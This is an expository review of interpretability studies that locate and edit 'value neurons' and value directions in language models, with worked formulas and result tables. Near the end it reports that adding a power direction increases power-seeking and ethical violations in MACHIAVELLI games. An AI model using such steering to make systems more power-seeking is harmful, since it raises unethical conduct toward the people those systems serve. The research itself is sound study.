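*Following the Whispers of Values* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called ValueExploration and applies it to twelve "Chinese Social Values". Some describe a person, such as integrity and friendliness, and others describe a country, such as prosperity and the rule of law, so the list does not correspond closely to Schwartz's ten values. The researchers used dilemmas because they consider questionnaires such as the World Values Survey a limited guide to how values affect decisions.

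GPT-4o-mini wrote the dilemmas in English and Chinese, using two types of conflict for each value. For dedication, one type set personal interests against social responsibilities. Each dilemma is a first-person story followed by two possible actions, one that upholds the value and one that violates it. For each value, the researchers used 6,000 stories to find neurons and another 200 to test the effect of switching them off. Each of the 6,000 also included a rationale for the action that upholds the value. The four models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and InternLM3 8B.

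To select neurons, Hu and colleagues fed the stories to a model and recorded how often each neuron was active, meaning that its activation was above zero. This gives a neuron twelve frequencies, one for each value. Dividing each frequency by the sum of all twelve gives shares p₁ to p₁₂, which add up to 1. The neuron's score is the entropy of these shares:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₂ ln p₁₂)

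A low score means that most of the neuron's activity falls on one value or a few. The table shows some invented cases.

| Share of tokens on which the neuron is active | Shares after division | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for every value | 0.083 each | 2.48 |
| 40% for patriotism, 30% for each other value | 0.108 and 0.081 | 2.48 |
| 99% for patriotism, 1% for each other value | 0.9 and 0.009 | 0.56 |
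| 0.99% for patriotism, 0.01% for each other value | 0.9 and 0.009 | 0.56 |
| Some for patriotism, none for any other value | 1 and 0 | 0 |

The maximum entropy is ln 12, or 2.48. In the third row, the large share contributes 0.09 to the entropy and the eleven small ones together contribute 0.47. The neuron in the second row responds noticeably more to patriotism than to anything else, but its score is almost the maximum, so the method would never select it. The third and fourth rows have the same score, although one neuron is active a hundred times as often as the other. Hu and colleagues therefore also require a minimum frequency of activation before they link a neuron to a value. They can link one neuron to several values.

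They kept the 1.5% of neurons with the lowest entropy for English and the lowest 2% for Chinese. In Llama 3 8B, this is about 6,900 neurons for English and 9,200 for Chinese, counting all twelve values together. They then set the activations of the neurons for one value to zero and gave the model the test dilemmas again.

The model was prompted to rate its support for each action as a percentage and give a brief reason. This is somewhat like answering a questionnaire, but the model rates actions in a story rather than descriptions of itself, and it does not have to choose between the actions.

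### How specific the effects were

For each model and language, the results form a twelve-by-twelve table. Each cell shows how much support for one value's actions changed when the neurons for the same value or another were switched off. If the neurons are specific to their values, the largest falls should be on the diagonal, where the two values are the same.

Hu and colleagues report that the largest falls lie mainly on the diagonal in all four models. However, their criterion is lenient. They count a set of neurons as successfully identified if its own value is among the four that fall most, even if three other values fall further. Four of the twelve sets would be expected to pass by chance. Mistral had more successes than Llama 3, so some sets failed even this criterion, at least in Llama 3.

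The sets for justice and the rule of law shared many neurons and affected each other strongly. One possible explanation is that the model represents related values in related ways, as Schwartz's circle might suggest. Another is that stories about either value mention courts, judges and rules.

The same ambiguity affects the whole method, which selects neurons by comparing stories about one value with stories about the others. Every story contains both an action that upholds the value and one that violates it, so the selection never compares the two. A neuron that responds to words about soldiers and flags would count as a patriotism neuron even if it had no effect on whether the model favoured patriotic actions. The test dilemmas come from the same two types of conflict for each value, so switching off such neurons could make the model worse at reading those stories. If it normally gave the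 patriotic action 80% support, its answer might then drift towards 50%, which would look like a weakened value in the results.

One of Hu and colleagues' comparisons fits this explanation. When they replaced their GPT-written stories for equality and the rule of law with texts from existing datasets on social bias and safety, the effects on those two values in Mistral became much smaller. Neurons tied to the subject matter of the stories would be easier to find with those stories. Neurons that stored equality should also respond to other texts about equality, unless those texts cover quite different subjects. Hu and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that their stories are of higher quality.

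Switching off the neurons found with Chinese texts had larger effects than switching off those found with English texts. Hu and colleagues suggest that Chinese texts give a stronger signal for Chinese values. However, they also switched off a third more neurons for Chinese than for English, which could by itself produce a larger effect.

### What random neurons would have added

Hu and colleagues report no test that switches off random neurons. The neurons for the other eleven values are a partial substitute, since the same method selected them, but the sets may differ in size and in how active their neurons are. The researchers acknowledge that they have only begun to explore whether the neurons causally affect value-driven behaviour.

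The simplest control is to switch off the same number of random neurons in each layer. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), a study of grammar, used this control. It identified 5,228 neurons, about 1.1% of a model's total, that seemed to respond to grammatical categories. Switching them off changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with about 3.6% for the random neurons.

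Even this control may be too weak, because many random neurons are nearly inactive, so setting them to zero hardly changes anything. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also matches the size of the change. If the intervention shifts a language neuron by two standard deviations of its normal activity, the control shifts a random neuron in the same layer by two standard deviations of that neuron's normal activity. In Llama 3.1 8B, shifting the random neurons had about 1% of the effect of shifting the language neurons, and it harmed the target language no more than other languages. Languages and grammatical categories are much easier to tell apart than values, so neither result makes it likely that value neurons would pass the same test.

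In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed directions in the residual stream rather than neurons. In OLMo 2 7B, removing the direction for one moral theme, such as care, impaired the model more on text about that theme than on text about the other five. He notes that this diagonal pattern alone is weak evidence. Since he did not compare it with the effect of removing random directions, he presents the result as preliminary and not as proof that each direction has a specific role.

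### Cultural neurons and predicted survey answers

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested random neurons and used World Values Survey questions. But they asked the models to predict how people would answer, not to give their own answers.

They looked for neurons that help a model answer multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries. They scored each neuron by the estimated effect of switching it off:

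score = n × (change in P for a small change in n)

Suppose a neuron's activation, n, is 2, and the probability of the correct answer, P, rises by 0.03 for each unit of n. Switching the neuron off should then lower P by about 0.06. This estimate assumes that P changes linearly with n, which may not hold for large changes. The method is fast because one calculation gives an estimate for every neuron, while switching neurons off one at a time takes a separate run for each.

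The researchers tried to exclude neurons that are needed for answering but have nothing to do with culture. They subtracted each neuron's score on a version that contained only the answer options. They also removed neurons that were important in a simple reading task whose answer was always a country name. Less than 1% of all neurons remained, mostly in the feed-forward layers, with some in the attention layers. The researchers selected these neurons using questions about food, work and sport, then tested them on questions about education, family and holidays.

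In WorldValuesBench, one of the other tests, the model predicts the most common survey answer in a given country. An exact match scores 100, and the score falls as the prediction gets further from the correct answer. On a question with a four-point scale where the most common answer is 1, a prediction of 2 scores 67. Random guessing scores about 50 on average.

The table compares switching off the selected neurons with switching off the same number of randomly chosen ones, averaged over ten draws. Bold marks a significant drop in the WorldValuesBench score.

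| Model | Everyday culture, random | Everyday culture, selected | WorldValuesBench, random | WorldValuesBench, selected | Common sense, random | Common sense, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.6 | 37.9 | 64.0 | **58.5** | 79.2 | 75.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.2 | 40.0 | 62.1 | 61.0 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 65.5 | 35.8 | 64.5 | **60.7** | 80.9 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.8 | 32.2 | 61.6 | **51.7** | 72.8 | 52.0 |
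| Phi-4 | 63.3 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 78.9 | 70.6 |
| Falcon3 10B | 57.6 | 35.5 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 78.9 | 71.9 |

Scores on knowledge of everyday culture fell by more than 20 points in all six models. Scores on predicting survey answers fell significantly in only three, and in Phi-4 and Falcon3 they were slightly higher than with random neurons switched off. Llama's prediction score fell almost to the level of guessing, but its common sense score also dropped by 21 points, so the damage was not limited to culture.

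Scores could vary widely between random draws. For Gemma 3 27B, the standard deviation of the WorldValuesBench score across the ten draws was 7 points, larger than most of the differences in the table. A study that used a single random draw could therefore find a large effect or none by chance.

For three models, these results are evidence that some neurons involved in cultural knowledge also help to predict what people in a country say about their values. They are not evidence about the models' own stated values, because a model could lose the ability to predict how Iranians answer a question about religion and still rate religion as unimportant when asked about itself. The results may be more relevant to the experiments in which a model answers as a member of a particular group, since that also requires knowledge about other people.

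The selected neurons also do not affect cultural questions in general. The highest-scoring one in Gemma 3 12B had a positive estimated effect on only 29% of the questions, and these covered different topics and countries. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that this neuron encodes pieces of knowledge rather than a signal that the question is about culture.

### A method that failed to replicate

Yamamoto and colleagues also tried an entropy method similar to the one in ValueExploration. Namazifard and Galke had used it in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) to select neurons that are active mainly on texts about one culture. When they set these neurons to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose most on texts about the target culture. Setting random neurons to zero had a negligible effect.

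Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce this result in Gemma 3 12B, and switching off the neurons they found this way had almost no effect on their question-answering tests. They suggest that such neurons may respond to characteristic patterns of words. Switching them off could then make a text harder to predict without affecting the model's knowledge of the culture. The two teams used different models and measured different outcomes, so the reason their results differ remains uncertain.

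Yamamoto and colleagues raise two general objections to counting how often a neuron is active. First, the count ignores negative activations, which can also carry information. Second, only some words of a text about a culture relate to that culture, whereas almost every word of a French text is recognisably French. The second objection applies equally to stories about values, in which most tokens are ordinary words such as "the" and "went".

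### Freezing political neurons during training

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied why training a model to give right-leaning answers on one topic, such as race, also moves its answers on others, such as the economy. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each of six topics they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of a model, gave both the same texts, and compared the activations of each neuron:

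score = √(average of (activation in right version − activation in left version)²)

Neurons above a threshold for all six topics counted as "general political neurons". They made up about 4.35% of the total, or roughly 20,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons above the threshold for one to five topics counted as "topic-specific" for each of those topics.

In one experiment, the researchers copied these neurons' activations from a right-leaning version of the model into the original while it was writing. Copying the general neurons' activations moved the original model's answers to the right on all topics, while copying those of the topic-specific neurons moved them mainly on the topic concerned. This tests whether the activations are sufficient to shift the answers; the researchers did not switch these neurons off. GPT-4o-mini labelled the free-text answers as left-leaning or right-leaning.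 The researchers also used propositions from the Political Compass Test, but rewrote them to invite open answers instead of a choice on the four-step scale.

In another experiment, they froze the general neurons, which still worked normally but could not be changed by training. This reduced the spread of the new stance to other topics by 20% on average, so most of the spread apparently remained.

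Freezing neurons can show where training makes its changes, but the original model's opinions may be located elsewhere. A neuron with the same activation in the left-leaning and right-leaning versions would score zero, even if the original model could not produce its stated opinion without it. Most of the selected neurons were in the last layers, where activations may differ simply because the two versions are about to output different words. If so, earlier layers have already determined the stance.

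### Moral judgments compared with other judgments

None of these studies tests whether the neurons are specific to one kind of value or are involved in any judgment of what is good or bad. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) is designed to test this. It covers base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using pairs of short phrases that differ in only one to three tokens.

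| Kind of judgment | Example (better / worse) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetics | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
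| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

In the first five kinds, unlike in the descriptive pairs, somebody's conduct or work can be good or bad by some standard. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and Liga and colleagues kept only those where at least four raters agreed with the intended meaning. The average moral rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

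The model completed each phrase followed by "is" or "is morally". Each phrase's score was the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. The strength of the model's preference is the better phrase's score minus the worse phrase's. If comforting the child scores 0.5 and mocking the child scores −0.2, the preference is 0.7. The model is therefore judging somebody's conduct, rather than describing itself, as in a questionnaire, or weighing two courses of action, as in a dilemma.

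### Why the comparison matters

Attention heads, the units of the attention part, show most clearly why matched comparisons matter. In an initial search, the researchers compared moral phrases with neutral ones that had different endings, such as "is typically", and picked ten heads in each model that seemed to specialise in morality. In 13 of the 14 models, these heads accounted for 1.3 to 2.1 times as large a share of the effect on moral phrases as on neutral ones.

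The specialisation disappeared when moral pairs were compared with pairs for other norms in identical sentences. With "morally" in the sentence, the heads' share for moral pairs was 1.00 times their share for other norms (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90.

Yet removing these heads has a much larger effect than removing random ones. On 400 short scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, removing them eliminated 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, while removing ten random heads eliminated 1 to 3%. A researcher with only the random control could have reported that these heads are specific to morality, although the models also use them to judge manners and garden design.

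### A small effect in Llama models

Liga and colleagues first counted the individual neurons that respond differently to moral pairs than to pairs about other norms. They found tens of thousands in each model, but this number means little. Even among moral pairs, 13 to 1,900 neurons responded differently to pairs about care than to the others. Some of the neurons that separate morality from manners may likewise respond to the subject, such as children and injuries rather than parties and hosts. The selection method in ValueExploration has the same problem.

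An ablation test is more informative. In each layer, the researchers used half of the pairs to select the 25 neurons that best separated moral pairs from other norms. On the other half, they replaced these neurons' activations with their average at the last token. They then swapped the halves, so no neurons were tested on the pairs used to select them. The table shows the percentage change in the model's preference for the better phrase, minus the average change for ten random sets of neurons with similar activity. Bold marks a fall specific to moral pairs.

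| Model | "is morally", moral pairs | "is morally", other norms | "is", moral pairs | "is", other norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +1 | −2 | **−9** | −1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −2 | −3 | −4 | −4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | −3 | **−8** | −2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | +1 | +1 | +7 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2 | −4 | **−5** | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | **−3** | 0 | **−9** | +1 |
| Gemma 2B | 0 | −3 | +13 | +1 |
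| Gemma 2B Instruct | 0 | 0 | −5 | +3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −4 | −6 | −7 | −8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | −1 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | −1 | −6 | +12 | +3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | −1 | −1 | +7 | +1 |

The fall was specific to moral pairs in five of the 28 combinations of model and sentence, all in Llama models. The largest of these falls removed 9% of the moral preference. The two largest changes for moral pairs were increases, of 13% in Gemma 2B and 12% in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, so switching off these neurons can also strengthen the preference they were supposed to support. The four Llama models are closely related, so their results are weaker evidence than four independent replications would be.

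Liga and colleagues then tested whether the remaining effect depends on morality or on the situation. They wrote pairs in which the same action harms either somebody else or the person acting, such as leaving a child's seatbelt unfastened or leaving one's own unfastened. The first is mainly a moral matter and the second a matter of prudence. On 23 such comparisons, switching off the neurons weakened both judgments about equally. The moral judgment fell more only in the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, by one or two percentage points. Most of the small effect therefore seems to depend on the kind of situation, such as a car journey without a seatbelt.

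Other neurons affect several kinds of judgment. The researchers selected the 25 neurons in each layer whose activation shifted most consistently between the better and worse versions of pairs about non-moral norms. When the sentence contained "morally", switching these neurons off weakened both moral and non-moral norm judgments in 10 of the 14 models. In eight of those 10, it also weakened descriptive judgments.

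The models distinguish morality from other standards. When asked what each phrase was "a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard that the human raters chose in 81 to 92% of cases. But the experiments found few neurons that were necessary for moral judgments but not for other judgments.

This negative result has limits. The researchers replaced activations only at the last token, so they would have missed neurons that act earlier in the phrase. They altered 800 neurons in the 8-billion-parameter models, and altering more might have had a more specific effect. Other neurons could have compensated for the altered ones, and replacing activations with an average instead of zero could also have affected the result. The instruction-tuned models received plain text rather than a conversation, so they may behave differently as chatbots.

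### Matched items for a questionnaire

Researchers could apply the same kind of comparison to the PVQ by asking the model to rate the benevolence portraits, portraits for other values, and descriptions without an obvious value, such as "She writes in short sentences", all on the same six-step scale. If switching off "benevolence neurons" lowered all of these ratings, the neurons would probably be involved in using the scale. If it lowered the ratings of all the value portraits but not the plain descriptions, the neurons might respond to the phrase "It is important to her", which many PVQ portraits share. Only a fall concentrated on benevolence, and perhaps on its neighbours in Schwartz's circle, would suggest that the neurons have a specific role in that stated value. Some researchers doubt that switching neurons off can reveal much about values, and amplify the neurons instead.

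## Experiments that amplify neurons or add value directions

In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su and colleagues write that deactivating value neurons would be "meaningless". They don't explain why, but they treat each value as having an opposite, and a model that lost the neurons supporting security might only become worse at discussing security, without coming to favour risk. Their method, ValueLocate, therefore amplifies the neurons that support a value and suppresses those that support its opposite.

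### How ValueLocate selects and edits neurons

ValueLocate uses Schwartz's four higher-order groups instead of the ten values. For each group, the researchers used GPT-4o to write 80 descriptions of a person who holds its values and 80 of a person who holds the opposite ones. They also used it to write 15,000 questions about everyday decisions. The researchers then put a description before a question and told the model to "forget who you are and fully immerse yourself in the value described".

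For each prompt, they added up a neuron's activations over all the tokens and counted the neuron as active if the sum was above zero. They then compared how often it was active under the two kinds of description:

δ = (share of prompts for the value in which the neuron is active) − (share of prompts for the opposite in which it is active)

A neuron counts as supporting the value if δ is at least 0.03, or three percentage points, and as supporting the opposite if δ is −0.03 or lower. To strengthen the value, the researchers multiply the activation of each supporting neuron by 1 + δγ, where γ controls the strength of the edit and was 2 in the main experiments. For each opposing neuron, they set positive activations to zero and leave negative ones unchanged. To weaken the value, they swap the two treatments.

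The table works through one invented neuron of each kind.

| | Supporting neuron | Opposing neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Active in prompts for the value | 62% | 57% |
| Active in prompts for the opposite | 57% | 62% |
| δ | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Edit when γ = 2 | Multiply by 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.10 | Set to zero if positive |
| An activation of 2 becomes | 2.2 | 0 |

The supporting neuron is also active in most prompts for the opposite value, so its activity is not specific to conservation. The edit adds 0.2 to this neuron's activation and subtracts 2 from the other neuron's. Although Su and colleagues reject deactivation, much of their intervention may therefore consist of it. Their main results come from both changes together, so they do not cleanly test whether amplifying the supporting neurons alone is sufficient.

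The researchers chose the 3% threshold by trying several values. With a higher threshold they edited fewer neurons, so the value scores fell but the model wrote better text. At 3%, text quality had levelled off while the value scores were still fairly high. The threshold is a practical compromise, not a natural boundary between value neurons and other neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B it selected less than 0.4% of the neurons, an average of at most about 57 of the 14,336 in each layer, and most of them were in the middle layers. A different threshold would have given a different count of the neurons that carry a value.

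### Results on the PVQ-40

Su and colleagues tested four models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on the PVQ-40, on ValueBench and on 100 of their own questions for each group of values. To score the PVQ-40, they had a language model judge, on a scale from 1 to 5, how strongly each answer reflected the target group of values, and they averaged ten such judgments per answer. They distrust the usual method of averaging the tested model's own ratings because they think an item about wanting to be rich can elicit a superficial answer or a mere number without revealing what the model values.

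The table shows the scores for Llama 3.1 8B after edits meant to strengthen or weaken each group.

| Group | Own questions, strengthened | Own questions, weakened | PVQ-40, strengthened | PVQ-40, weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 | 2.21 | 4.55 | 2.23 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 2.30 | 4.48 | 2.38 |
| Conservation | 4.15 | 1.86 | 4.02 | 1.91 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 1.20 | 3.95 | 1.23 |

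The two edits produce answers that differ by 2.1 to 2.9 points on a scale that spans four. The results on the PVQ-40 are close to those on the researchers' own questions, so the effect is not limited to the kind of question they used to find the neurons. However, the published tables don't include scores for the unedited model, so they don't show how far each edit moved it. Without those scores, it is also hard to interpret the comparison with three older methods of selecting neurons, which other researchers developed for other purposes. When strengthening a value in Llama, the best of these reached PVQ-40 scores only 0.20 to 0.33 points lower than ValueLocate's. If the unedited model scored around 3, neurons selected in quite different ways would be nearly as effective as ValueLocate's.

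The random-neuron control gives clearer support. When Su and colleagues edited between 10 and 50 of the selected neurons, the scores rose with the number of neurons, while editing the same number of random neurons made no substantial difference. But this control is informative only if the random neurons received changes as large as those to the selected ones, and Su and colleagues don't report whether they did. A typical random neuron has a δ close to zero, so an edit based on its own δ would multiply its activation by almost exactly 1 and have almost no effect.

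The scores also measure only the group that each edit targeted. If the model's values behave like a person's, raising openness to change should lower conservation, but an edit that made every answer more enthusiastic could raise all four groups. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the groups overlap, since enjoying life belongs to both openness to change and self-enhancement. They also acknowledge that they did not evaluate factual accuracy or reasoning after the edits.

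### The role-play objection

ValueLocate selects neurons by comparing a model told to adopt a value with the same model told to adopt the opposite. The selected neurons may therefore help the model play a role. Some may respond directly to the description of the value, because the researchers included its tokens when they summed the activations.

The test questions contain no such description, but they do instruct the model to imagine being a real person and to answer with its authentic thoughts and emotions. The edit can therefore change answers without an instruction to adopt a value, but it might do so by having the same effect as such an instruction. In that case, the neurons would help explain how a model plays someone who values security, but would reveal little about why it rates security as it does without an assigned role.

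Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared how models express values with and without prompting. They collected 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations on subjects related to Schwartz's values and had models answer them. In the unprompted condition, the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) was empty. In the prompted condition, it contained an instruction to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then labelled whether each response expressed that value, and agreed with human annotators on 91.5% of a 300-item sample.

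For each value and layer, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each response and calculated a difference in means:

value direction = average over responses that express the value − average over responses that do not

They did this separately for each condition. In a residual stream with only two numbers, if responses expressing achievement averaged (5, 3) and the others averaged (3, 2), the direction would be the difference, (2, 1). To strengthen achievement, the researchers multiply this direction by a chosen factor and add the result to the residual stream at every token in one layer. With a factor of 4, they would add (8, 4).

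In the prompted condition, the model always received an instruction to prioritise the value, so the prompted direction also separates responses in which the model obeyed the instruction from those in which it did not. The unprompted direction does not, because its responses were generated without such an instruction.

### Removing the overlap between the two directions

In all ten values, the prompted and unprompted directions point partly the same way. To find out what each adds on its own, Han and colleagues removed from one direction, u, the part that lies along the other, v:

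u without v = u − (u·v / v·v) v

Here u·v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching numbers. If the unprompted direction u is (2, 1) and the prompted direction v is (3, −1), then u·v is 5 and v·v is 10. Subtracting half of v from u leaves (0.5, 1.5), which is at a right angle to v. Applying the same procedure to v leaves (1, −2).

The researchers added all four directions to Qwen 2.5 7B and measured the change in the target value, averaged over the ten values. The model answered the PVQ on the usual six-step scale and, in a separate test, answered the PVQ-40 in free text, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. The table shows the gains in English.

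| Direction added | Six-step answers | Free-text answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.52 |

The gains in the first column are large. In a related test, the unsteered model averaged 2.92, so a gain of 2.44 would raise it to 5.36. The unprompted direction, taken from responses without any value prompt, works nearly as well as the prompted one at changing questionnaire answers. This counts against the view that such interventions only trigger role-play.

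Removing the overlap between the two directions reduces the unprompted direction's effect on the six-step answers by about 88%, but the prompted direction's effect by only 46%. Length alone is unlikely to explain this difference. Removing the overlap shortens two directions from the same layer by the same proportion, because that proportion depends only on the angle between them. The researchers found that effects grow roughly in proportion to the strength of the intervention, so both directions should have kept a similar share of their effect if only length mattered.

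The prompted direction therefore contains something extra that raises the ratings. Han and colleagues find that this prompted-only remainder makes models more compliant with instructions in general. In free text, however, the two remainders have almost the same effect. Results averaged over English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean show the same pattern. The unprompted remainder raises the six-step answers by 0.47 and the prompted one by 1.62, but they raise the free-text scores by 0.48 and 0.52. A study that used only the six-step scale would have greatly overestimated the difference between the two remainders.

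The role-play objection is therefore partly right. Prompted and unprompted responses share a component that can change stated values, but instructing a model to adopt a value adds a second component. ValueLocate's prompts could have selected neurons that contribute to either one.

### Possible confusion with subject matter

Han and colleagues chose the layer for each intervention partly by its effect on the PVQ, so the PVQ gains may be somewhat larger than they would be on a questionnaire that played no part in the choice. They also used the strongest intervention that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than five points. The model remained usable, but some of its PVQ answers could still reflect mild damage from the intervention.

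The shared component could also reflect differences in topic, because the responses that express a value may answer different questions from the ones that don't. In a published example for achievement, the response that expresses the value is about getting a higher salary, while the other is about how to stop basing one's self-worth on productivity. A direction that separates such responses could partly represent the topic of ambition and careers. Both conditions used the same messages, so their directions would share this topic component.

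Two further results make a purely verbal explanation less likely. Directions taken from English responses also raised PVQ scores in the four other languages. The researchers tested the power and benevolence directions in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records how often a player seeks power or breaks ethical rules.

| Direction added | Change in power-seeking | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
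| Power, unprompted | +6.6% | +9.0% |
| Power, prompted | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Benevolence, unprompted | −3.2% | −9.8% |
| Benevolence, prompted | −3.1% | −7.5% |

The directions thus affect simulated conduct in the expected way, although these results cover only two values and one model. The results also connect questionnaire answers with choices more directly than a change in ratings alone would. However, like the role-playing and training experiments described earlier, these experiments change answers and choices at the same time.

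### From directions to neurons

Even a precise value direction could be the sum of small contributions from thousands of neurons and attention heads. Han and colleagues therefore looked for neurons whose output directions point the same way as the value directions.

For each value, the prompted and unprompted directions define a plane. The researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find two perpendicular axes in this plane, a shared axis and an axis of difference. For example, if the unprompted direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the prompted one is (0.8, −0.6), the shared axis is (1, 0) and the axis of difference is (0, 1), with the unprompted direction on its positive side and the prompted one on its negative side. If one direction is much longer than the other, the "shared" axis leans towards it, so the label is only approximate.

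The researchers then projected each neuron's output direction onto the plane, kept the 15% with the longest projections, and sorted them by angle. A neuron with a projection of (0.9, 0.2) is about 13 degrees from the shared axis, so it counts as shared. One with a projection of (0.1, 0.8) is about 7 degrees from the unprompted side, so it counts as unprompted-only. A neuron more than 30 degrees from every axis belongs to none of these groups.

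To test the neurons, they multiplied the activations in one group by 7 in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 2 in the other models. The table shows the change in the six-step PVQ answers. "All" is the average for the five languages.

| Model | Shared, English | Shared, all | Unprompted-only, English | Unprompted-only, all | Prompted-only, English | Prompted-only, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.28 | +1.44 | +0.03 | +0.39 | +0.66 | +0.86 |
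| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.07 | +0.72 | +0.43 | +0.47 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | +0.34 | −0.44 | +0.35 | −0.44 | +0.39 | −0.37 |

In the two larger models, amplifying the shared neurons raised the target scores most. These scores come from the model's own answers on the questionnaire scale, unlike ValueLocate's judge scores, so they are more direct evidence that amplifying neurons can change stated values. But the researchers found more shared neurons than neurons of the other two kinds, so part of the difference may come from how many they amplified. The smallest model's results don't support the distinction. Amplifying any of the three groups had about the same effect in English, and in Korean it lowered the score by 1.4 to 1.6 points. Because the fall was similar for every group, it looks more like damage to the model's Korean than a change in its values.

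The results also offer little support for the idea that a small set of neurons holds a value. Depending on the cut-offs, Han and colleagues counted between 5,663 and 36,929 shared neurons in Qwen 2.5 7B. Su and colleagues selected less than 0.4% of the neurons in Llama, but they used a different model, criterion and threshold. Both results depend on the cut-offs the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how many neurons a model needs to hold a value.

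Most of the selected neurons have no obvious connection to values. GPT-4o-mini read the passages of ordinary text that activated each neuron most strongly and briefly described what they had in common. Under a strict cut-off, 8.7% of the neurons had a description related to values, and under a looser one, 5.0% did. Those with a clear description included a shared neuron for security that responded to risk, safety and overloaded systems. Prompted-only neurons tended to respond to keywords such as "warning" and "threat", while unprompted-only ones responded to broader situations, such as working on a personal project and overcoming setbacks. The other neurons may still contribute to value-laden text, but the term "value neurons" describes the direction of their output rather than what activates them.

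### How well the directions recover Schwartz's circle

If the shared axes relate to each other as people's values do, they should form something like Schwartz's circle. Han and colleagues reduced the ten axes to points on a two-dimensional map. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the map retained 72.5% of the variation between the axes, and values from the same higher-order group tended to lie near each other.

They then rotated and rescaled each model's map to fit the theoretical circle. The R² of this fit is 1 if the map matches the circle exactly and lower otherwise. They repeated the calculation with random directions and with the value labels shuffled.

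| Model | Groups, shared axes | Groups, random directions | Groups, shuffled labels | Ten values, shared axes | Ten values, random directions | Ten values, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The R² for the four groups is 0.71, but random directions already reach 0.56 because four points are easy to rotate into a reasonable fit. For the ten values, the fit is poor in every model and clearly better than for random directions only in Qwen 2.5 7B. In the other two models, the difference is less than 0.01 and the confidence intervals overlap. The axes do fit better than shuffled labels, so the arrangement is not entirely arbitrary, but these results support a rough division into related groups more than a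 circle of ten values.

Rozen and colleagues' Value Anchor experiments suggest that models learn which values go together in people. A model could learn this without favouring any of those values, so even answers that arranged the values in a perfect circle would be limited evidence of the model's own values.

### Leakage into other values

Raising a model's achievement score can also change its scores on the other nine values. In *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call an unintended rise in another value "leakage". They found a lot of it with ConVA, an earlier method that adds a value direction to the residual stream. In Llama 3 8B, steering towards achievement also increased power, stimulation and values from other parts of the circle.

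Their own method, NeVA, starts with 100 pairs of texts for each value. The texts in a pair have a similar context, but only one expresses the value, which reduces the problem of different topics. The researchers use 70% of the pairs to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the residual stream at the last token whether a text expresses the value:

P(expresses the value) = σ(W·h + b)

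Here h is the residual stream, W is a learned direction, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. The method keeps only layers where the probe classifies more than 95% of the remaining texts correctly.

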